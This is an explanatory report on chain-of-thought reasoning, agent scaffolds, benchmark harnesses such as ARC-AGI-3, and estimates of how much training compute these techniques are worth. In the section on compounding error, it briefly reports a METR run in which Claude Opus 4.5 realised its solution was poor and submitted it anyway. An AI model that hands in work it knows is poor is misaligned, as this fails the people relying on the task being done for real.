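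Small models sometimes learn the procedure. Li and colleagues trained transformers on rearrangements of five objects, with and without written steps. Models that write steps also get extra information in training because they see the intermediate results. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. This group mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five options, while the models with written steps did well.

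In other cases, training fails to find a solution that must exist. He and colleagues trained models to write down only some of the running results, so that each step had to combine several rearrangements. These models never did better than guessing. Yet models of the same depth had followed about 30 rearrangements in one run when training corrected them at every position, so a model of that depth can clearly combine two or three.

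Large reasoning models can struggle too. The same researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the rearrangements described in words as rotations of an object. It got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. On longer lists it never got more than 7.5% right, even though it could write as much reasoning as it chose and, according to the theorems, a few lines of careful bookkeeping would have been enough.

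The theorems are therefore only partly useful for forecasting. They explain why writing out steps removes a limit that bigger models raise only slowly. But how far a particular model gets beyond that limit depends on its training, and only experiments can measure it.

### The first prompting experiments

The experiments that made chain-of-thought popular came before most of this theory. In early 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They put eight example problems in the prompt, with either only the answers or full worked solutions. The worked solutions raised the largest PaLM model's score from about 18% to 57%, with no further training.

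The benefit of chain-of-thought depended on the model's size. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters gained nothing, and some did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. At first, then, chain-of-thought was an extra benefit of building a large model.

Wei's group also had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, which did no better than answering directly. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this result, since a dot is the same whatever the question and so can't carry an intermediate result to the next run.

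A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, the same sentence that impressed porby. With this prompt, the accuracy of an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family rose from about 18% to 79% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from about 10% to 41% on GSM8K. Other researchers found that worked examples could help even when the steps in them were wrong.

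Neither a one-sentence prompt containing no mathematics nor examples containing incorrect mathematics could have taught the models how to solve the problems. The models must already have learned most of the necessary skills in training, but they couldn't use them when answering directly. This is why scores could jump so quickly in 2022. Later gains had to come from better or longer reasoning.

### Which tasks gain

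If written steps help by adding sequential computation, they should help most on tasks that need a lot of it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and collected earlier published comparisons. They reported large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones on other kinds of task.

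The split appears even within MMLU, a set of exams in dozens of subjects. Direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought there, except where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This fits the mechanism, because remembering which treaty ended a war takes little sequential computation, and if the fact isn't in the parameters, writing for longer won't put it there. The result also fits Steinhardt's view that progress on MMLU came mainly from better models and scale.

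Much of the gain from chain-of-thought in mathematics and logic came from carrying out calculations correctly. On such problems, a symbolic solver (ordinary software for exact calculation) did better than the model's written steps. A model with the right tool could therefore hand over some of the work it does through chain-of-thought.

These findings come from models that researchers prompted to write out steps, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Training a model to reason could widen the range of tasks that benefit from writing out steps, for example by teaching it to check a draft or try a second approach. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a jump on a mathematics benchmark in 2022 or 2023 as an equal jump in general ability.

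### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that trained reasoning had limits of its own. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. They compared reasoning models with near-identical models that did not reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

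On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, all the models scored close to zero. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles neared that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even with the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before.

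This fits poorly with the argument from sequential computation, under which a model with room to write should be able to keep making moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within weeks, makes three main objections: some of the puzzles were impossible, the models' output length was limited, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its human author credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

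The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. The larger versions used a boat for three, and with six or more pairs that puzzle has no solution, so a score of zero on it isn't evidence about a model's ability.

The output limit explains only some of the remaining failures. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves about two tokens per move, too few for any model to write out the solution. But the models began to fail at eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves and the limit leaves about 250 tokens per move, which should be ample.

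Small errors that add up could explain much of the collapse at that size. If a model gets 99.5% of moves right, and one wrong move ruins the solution, it will complete 255 moves about 28% of the time and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than 1% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. If that accuracy rose to 99.99%, the model would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time.

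A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disk tower, but got through more than 100 moves on a 10-disk one. In the river-crossing puzzle, it went wrong after about four moves, even in the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues think larger river-crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

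The experiments are good evidence that models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably and did better on familiar ones, but weak evidence of a permanent barrier. Even then, different models collapsed at different points, and those models are now several generations old. The puzzles also required a model to write out every move itself, whereas a short program can print all the moves for a Tower of Hanoi of any size.

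### What models can do without written steps

Researchers can also judge how much written steps contribute by removing them. He et al. did this with four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They let each model reason, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for strong American high-school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

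Cutting a model's reasoning short gave little support to some researchers' suspicion that models settle on an answer early and that much of the written reasoning is unnecessary. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its reasoning on the AIME problems, it got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in that half in 38% of cases. If the model had settled on its answers from the start, it should have scored much higher.

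These models had learned to reason before answering, so requiring an immediate answer may understate what they could do with practice. To test models more fairly, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first showed them ten problems with immediate answers. He used 907 fairly easy competition problems that a good student could do in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model from late 2025, solved 45% with no written steps and about twice as many, 91%, with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

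Greenblatt also expressed the results as a time horizon. Without written steps, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME participant three and a half minutes, and this horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more trustworthy than the number of minutes.

Filler helps recent models a little. When Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 read the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and its answer, its score rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question several times also helped. Models from before 2024 had gained nothing from this kind of filler. The result is compatible with the theorems, because filler gives a model more positions at which to calculate in parallel but doesn't allow a longer sequence of calculations. The row of dots in Wei's experiment would probably be a little more useful today.

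Recent models have also improved at combining facts without writing out steps. One of Greenblatt's questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model that writes out its steps can easily note that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Otherwise, it has to find the age and use it to look up the element in the same run. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that models taught invented facts, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two of them without writing, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. On Greenblatt's questions, which use only real facts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions right. Claude Opus 4, a few months older, got 31% and 7%. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

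Models have made these gains without getting much deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote, estimates the depth of many open models with a measure like the one for Gemma. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 operations per token, and depth has grown slowly for years. Direct answers must have improved mostly because models make better use of each layer. For longer sequences of calculation, developers have relied on models writing more.

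The number of calculations a model can do in sequence without writing anything down may be starting to grow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI's most capable models before Astra may have been only about as deep as GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those models. Some reports suggest that Astra passes text through the same layers more than once. In principle, a model could gain as much depth by writing two extra tokens, though a token carries far less information than the internal values that pass between layers. Researchers have also built experimental models that feed those internal values back into the next run without turning them into words, so they could do long sequences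 of calculations while writing almost nothing down.

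## What does a scaffold add to a model?

A scaffold lets a model act and feeds the results back to it, giving it a chance to correct mistakes. This helps models a great deal, but a simple scaffold may provide most of the benefit. Comparisons from 2026 differ on how much a more elaborate scaffold adds, partly because their baseline scaffolds vary widely in quality.

### The parts

In a 2026 analysis of how much scaffolds matter, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use "scaffold" to mean all the software and written material around a model. Most of what they list fits under seven headings.

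| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model its goal and how to work, sometimes with written guidance for one kind of task |
| Tools | Carry out actions the model asks for, such as a web search, a file edit or a command in a terminal |
| Memory and context management | Choose which earlier text the model gets to read on each call |
| Planning | Asks the model for a list of steps before it acts, and often keeps the list in view |
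| Checking | Runs tests, or asks the model to criticise its own work |
| Calls to other models | Hand part of the job to a different model or to a fresh copy of the same one |
| Choice among attempts | Has the model try several times and keeps one result, by vote or by score |

Most scaffolds also have a stopping rule, such as a limit on tokens. Few scaffolds use all of these parts. Minerva's, for example, was little more than worked examples in the prompt and a vote among 64 solutions.

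A scaffold also provides the model's memory. The model's parameters don't change during a task, so it has access to its earlier work only through what the scaffold passes back. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much the scaffold can pass back. When a long task overflows the window, the scaffold can drop the oldest text, or it can have the model write a summary and continue from that, a method developers call compaction.

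### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a customer complains of being charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A coding agent might deal with the complaint as follows.

1. The scaffold calls the model with the complaint, some general instructions and descriptions of four tools: search the files, read a file, edit a file, run a command.
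2. The model asks for a search for "delivery". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a list of three files, to the text.
3. The model asks for the likeliest file. One line in it makes delivery free if the total is greater than 50.
4. The model requests an edit from "greater than" to "at least", then asks to run the shop's tests.
5. One of the 42 tests fails. The checkout no longer charges for delivery, but the invoice still adds £4. The scaffold adds the error message to the text.
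6. The model searches again, finds a second copy of the rule in the invoice code, corrects it and reruns the tests. They all pass.
7. The model outputs a short summary and asks for no more tools, so the scaffold stops.

The model chose every action here, and the scaffold only carried them out. But if the model had seen only the complaint and the first file, it would have changed one line and left the invoice wrong, because it needed the result of the failed test to find that there was more to fix.

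A more elaborate scaffold might prompt the model for a plan first, have a second copy review the edit, or run the whole process five times and keep a version that passes the tests. None of that would help much with a bug this small. On a job that takes hundreds of rounds, the scaffold would also need a way to choose which earlier material to drop from the model's context.

### Compounding error

Even a fairly reliable agent will usually fail at a long task if every step has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%.

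This is the same arithmetic that may explain part of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, and it assumes that an error, once made, stays in place. In the delivery example it did not. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and the model then redoes the step. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The check catches 40 of the wrong ones, so 960 results stand, and 950 of those are right. That is an effective reliability of 99%. In general, if p is the reliability of a single attempt and c is the share of errors caught, then

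effective reliability = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

| Reliability per attempt | Errors caught | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 36% | 0.6% |
| 95% | half | 59% | 7% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | none | 82% | 37% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

A check that catches four in five errors therefore helps about as much as using a model that makes a fifth as many errors. It also adds little work, since the agent repeats only about four steps in every hundred. The two improvements multiply, as the last row shows, so a good check lets a better model complete much longer tasks.

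Success on real tasks can be more or less likely than this calculation suggests. Many tasks can still succeed after a small error. In others, an agent may notice a mistake only many steps later, or may be unable to undo it, as when it has sent an email or deleted a file. It may also notice a mistake and do nothing. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which allowed a limited number of queries, the same model used most of them through an automated script that did not print the answers. The scaffold supplied feedback in the first case and would have done so in the second if the script had printed the answers, but recovery also depends on how the model uses that feedback.

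### Why the agents of 2023 stalled

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had most of the parts in the table. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards wrote Auto-GPT, and a venture capitalist came up with BabyAGI. Both programs kept a to-do list. GPT-4 worked on a task from the list, added new tasks based on the result, and reordered the list. Auto-GPT could also browse the web and store notes outside the context window. Herd predicted that such loops would make models much more capable.

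Auto-GPT became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it accomplished little for its users. In *On AutoGPT*, written that spring, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it got distracted or confused, repeated itself and left work half-finished. Some people found it useful for market research, but most of the successes he had heard of were things GPT-4 or Bing could already do with some guidance from a person.

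Mowshowitz expected quick improvement because many of the faults looked easy to fix. Software can detect that an agent is repeating itself, but it's harder to decide what the agent should do instead. The programs relied on GPT-4 for that decision and for judging when a task was finished. In terms of the formula, p was low and c probably was too, since a model that has written a bad market report is not well placed to notice that it's bad. Each mistake could then generate more work as the to-do list grew.

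Voyager, a research agent, came out within weeks of Auto-GPT and similar agents and did much better with the same kind of model. It played Minecraft by writing small programs that controlled a character in the game. Its scaffold had the model choose a next goal suited to what the character already had, gave it a text description of the game and any error messages from its program, and asked it to check whether the goal had been met. The scaffold also saved programs that worked so the agent could reuse them in later ones. Performance fell when the researchers removed parts of the scaffold one at a time, which is better evidence than Auto-GPT's popularity that a scaffold can improve what a model does.

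Voyager's designers had advantages that Auto-GPT's users did not. It is easy to check whether a Minecraft program has produced an iron pickaxe, and a failed attempt does little harm. They had also built the scaffold for one game. Voyager's success therefore supports the claim that a good scaffold can help a lot in a setting with clear feedback, but not Herd's hope that a general loop would help with nearly anything.

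In a later reassessment, added below *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd attributes much of the delay to the models. They needed special training to reason well in steps, and they misread web pages until they could process images of them. The code behind web pages is often messy, and developers lost time building workarounds for it. The special training and the image processing both changed the model more than the scaffold. Herd adds that people had been more enthusiastic about building better models than better agents, so progress may have been slow partly because few people were working on agents.

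### Large differences on one leaderboard

By 2026 there was enough data to compare scaffolds across many models. Gundlach and colleagues did this for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of agents on tests of skills such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. It typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the specific test.

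In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Better algorithms are estimated to cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that progress. Most specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

In the same study, the test and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variance in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

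That result is easy to overinterpret, because how much of the variance a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the sample. All 18 models were at or near the frontier when they were released. If the sample had included GPT-2, which could hardly have used a tool, the choice of model would have explained far more of the variance. Holding cost constant probably also hides part of the benefit of a more expensive model.

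The gains differed by model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis for research, a scaffold that let the model debug its own programs made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another in the general scaffold on GAIA had only a 58% chance of beating it in the specialised one. About half the switches between scaffolds in the data resembled the one on ScienceAgentBench, and about half the one on GAIA.

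Gundlach and colleagues note several limits to their findings. Nearly all the comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better. The baseline is also unusual in requiring the model to write Python code for every action, even searching the web. Some specialised scaffolds may fit their own test too closely to be useful elsewhere. The data don't show how much memory, planning and other parts each contribute, and there isn't enough data over time to show whether scaffolds are improving.

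### No difference in METR's comparison

METR found almost no difference between scaffolds, even though some of those it compared look quite different. It normally measures time horizons with one of two scaffolds of its own.

In ReAct, the model acts, reads the result and acts again, much like the bare loop in the delivery example. Triframe adds steps before each action. One copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then takes only the highest-rated action.

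Many people suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because companies had put so much work into their own coding products. So METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Both products give the model much longer instructions, including advice to keep to-do lists. Codex is otherwise a simple loop with a better file editor, while Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search files or plan.

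To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

METR lists reasons why Claude Code and Codex might perform better than they did in its tests. Its versions of the products had minor technical faults, and OpenAI had trained a variant of GPT-5 specially for Codex, though METR doubted that this variant would more than double the time horizon. Both products are also mostly meant for working alongside a person, while METR's agents worked alone. Even with no user present, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted.

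This conflicts less with the leaderboard results than it seems to, because the two comparisons were different. METR compared scaffolds that all had a working loop, suitable tools and plenty of tokens, and measured the length of the tasks the agent could complete, not the cost of running it. The leaderboard compared specialised scaffolds with a rather awkward general one, and its most striking result was about cost. Together they suggest that a poor scaffold can hold a model back badly, but that adding more machinery to a sensible one soon stops helping. METR also saw signs that the best scaffold depends on the model. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

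### What a missing memory costs

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a scaffold can take away. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trial and error. The score reflects how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the private games in ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness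 dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves and compacted old context instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. It needed less reasoning before each move because its earlier conclusions were still available.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize has since begun to publish two scores. One uses the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and requires the model to decide what to write down for later. The other uses a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories.

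| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives that model's standard score and both of Gemini's. The harness can also change the models' ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, but its best score of 97.7% was slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

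Better models still made a large difference. On the private games with the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which no change of scaffold can explain. The best published score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, but that overstates how much the new model contributed. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings in July, so their users had been getting some of that improvement before it appeared on the leaderboard.

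Memory also made extra reasoning almost unnecessary. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". If "none" means that the model had no private reasoning to keep, then compaction must account for much of the gain. But the setting may not switch reasoning off completely.

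Besides memory, a scaffold can give a model a method for solving problems. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games from 38.3% with OpenAI's settings to 95.35%. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The higher score is somewhat inflated because they reran games with scores below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. They had also worked out in advance what kind of method would suit these games, so the score partly reflects their work rather than the model's.

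GPT-6 Astra then did something similar without Schema. With only its own notes, it recorded the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Within about two months, a model could come up with a method that people had previously built into a scaffold.

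### What Christiano and Habryka expected

In the summer of 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed in public about whether this would happen. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and Habryka runs the forum LessWrong. They were debating whether it was safe to publish information about agents, and their answers depended on how they expected agents to improve.

Christiano expected AI systems to learn the steps people take when they think and combine them into longer work. He predicted that the gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with chain-of-thought, tools and decomposition would keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that handing subproblems to separate model calls, each with only part of the context, would help about as much as chain-of-thought had. He guessed that training a model end to end, on whether it completes whole tasks,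 would make "at most marginal differences".

Habryka thought that hand-built systems for splitting a task among subprocesses hardly worked. He had been looking for a task where one clearly beat a good prompt, and had not found a convincing example until another commenter pointed to Voyager. Even then, he suspected that people built such elaborate scaffolds mainly because they couldn't train the model themselves. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a good agent, it would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and a small amount of much simpler scaffolding.

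Habryka was mostly right about the method, since developers did train models extensively by reinforcement learning, and this made much more than a marginal difference. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, as they do when deployed. METR's results are also evidence against elaborate decomposition, since neither Triframe's committees nor Claude Code's extra copies clearly outperformed simpler loops. Christiano's even bet on separate calls has not succeeded, at least on those tasks.

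Christiano was right that models would continue to need written steps and tools. Opus 4.5 still solved twice as many competition problems with written reasoning as without it, and the agents of 2026 still search files, run tests and edit code much as people do. Training moved decisions from the scaffold into the model, but the model still needs something to carry them out. Developers now work on the model and scaffold together. OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies gain an advantage from training a model inside their own scaffold, though their data can't confirm it. If they do, it will get harder to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

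Christiano also argued that work on agents in 2023 would partly bring forward gains that were coming anyway. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents. He thought this left easy improvements to agents unmade, and that somebody would make them as soon as agents looked profitable. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he considered any slowdown from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He took a similar view of chain-of-thought, which several people had discovered independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020.

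His half-day is a guess, because nobody can observe how fast agents would have improved without Auto-GPT. But the direction of his estimate seems right. Money and staff did move to agents once the models were good enough, and little of what hobbyists built in 2023 seems like it would have been hard to build later. On his figure, about half of any speed-up in AI progress from better agents would last.

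## How much training compute are these techniques worth, and how many years?

On the tests that suit them best, chain-of-thought and agent scaffolds have each improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. On many other tests, chain-of-thought prompting was worth at most a doubling of compute. A single tenfold gain brings a milestone forward by between eight months and two and a half years, depending on how fast AI is otherwise progressing. The effect is larger if such gains keep coming, and forecasters mainly disagree about whether they will.

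### Measuring a technique in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, measuring it takes four steps.

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with a given amount of compute, and test it without the technique.
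2. Test the same model with the technique.
3. Work out how much training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute used in step 1.

Doing this properly means training many large models, so they relied on others' published results. These often give a lower bound. If a small model with the technique beats a large one without it, the technique is worth at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's.

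For chain-of-thought, they used Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K word problems, written steps improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than an upgrade to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute. On an artificial task that involves joining letters, written steps helped even the 8-billion-parameter model more than an upgrade to 540 billion did, which implies a gain equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute.

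Where the published results include no such pair, a formula can fill the gap. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to the score, and the technique adds d points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/b)

For example, one research group improved a verifier, a model that rates solutions to mathematics problems, by having people mark each step of the solutions it learned from. This added 8 points. Using 200 times more training compute had added 20 points, or about 8.7 for each tenfold increase, so marking the steps had the same effect as using about 8 times more training compute (10^(8/8.7)).

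The formula gives enormous results when b is small. Plain PaLM's score on the MATH benchmark rose by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in size. Mathematical training and voting raised the smallest version's score by 24 points, a gain of a million by the formula. Davidson and colleagues got 1.2 million with a slightly different fit, and called some of these estimates implausibly high. The size of the estimate reflects how little PaLM improved at competition mathematics as it grew, more than the strength of the techniques.

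### Five classes of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques they reviewed into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
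| Prompting | Chain-of-thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times as much |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several approaches | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times as much |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | About 200 times as much |
| Data | A small model trained on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

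According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the one-time cost of adapting the model, not the extra compute for each answer, which hardly matters in a demonstration but adds up quickly in a product with millions of users.

The figure for agents comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. LATS has the model propose five next steps, reflect on each, and search up to eight levels deep. This takes 80 calls, while a direct answer takes one. GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold difference in compute is an outside estimate. On a question-answering test, the formula gave LATS a gain of about 400, but from only two data points.

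### Where the unit breaks down

The gain from chain-of-thought looks much smaller on other models and tests. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimated it again by comparing models with 52 and 175 billion parameters on eight tests. On seven, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. The eighth, the only mainly mathematical test, gave no usable figure because, without written steps, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

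Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since chain-of-thought helps most with mathematics and logic. The comparison with PaLM also overstated the technique's value, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and upgrading to it therefore helped less than it could have. For forecasts of general ability, the lower figures are probably the better guide to what prompting alone achieved.

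The gains from other techniques vary even more with how they are measured. Training models to follow instructions, as OpenAI did, was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times as much training compute when judged by human preference and more than 130 times as much on a few standard language tests, but it gave no gain on many others. Researchers may also prefer to publish results on tests on which their technique does well.

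The unit has no meaning for many agents. A bare language model can't run a program or browse the web, however much compute went into its training, so step 3 has no answer. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. Gundlach and colleagues did this in their 2026 leaderboard analysis, but they measured accuracy and running costs rather than training compute.

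A larger model can provide some of what a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to reproduce, without a scaffold, what a "teacher" model did with one. Models of the same size as the teacher never matched it, but larger models, or models with longer chains of thought, narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

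It is also unclear how the gains combine. Multiplying the first four in the table gives a factor of about 47,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues doubt that anyone could get that much by using all four on one task, and expect diminishing returns. One likely reason is that techniques often correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 40 problems wrong. Written steps would fix 20 of them and a calculator would also fix 20, but 15 of those are the same problems, so using both would fix 25 rather than 40. Few studies reported both separate and combined results, so the size of this overlap is unknown.

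Each of these figures describes a single point in time, but forecasting requires a trend. A follow-up published with SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, produced only very rough estimates of that trend. It concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments, especially on how well enhancements combine.

Such experiments take little compute only when the models are small. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested several design changes on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, and compared how much training the model needed to predict text equally well with and without each change. This method wouldn't work for chain-of-thought, because models that small don't benefit from it.

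### The gain from reasoning training

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) gives the best estimate for trained reasoning. It uses a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's models to their scores, and estimates from it how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, each worth roughly a factor of three.

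These estimates depend on guesses about which models share a starting point. For example, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improvements besides reasoning training, the estimated gain from reasoning includes their effect. The gain also varied between tests. For one version of Claude, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA.

Reasoning training seems to help more widely than earlier prompting did. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than 5 points. Creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken were among the tasks that barely improved. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so they may overstate the benefit for other work.

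### Aschenbrenner's calculation

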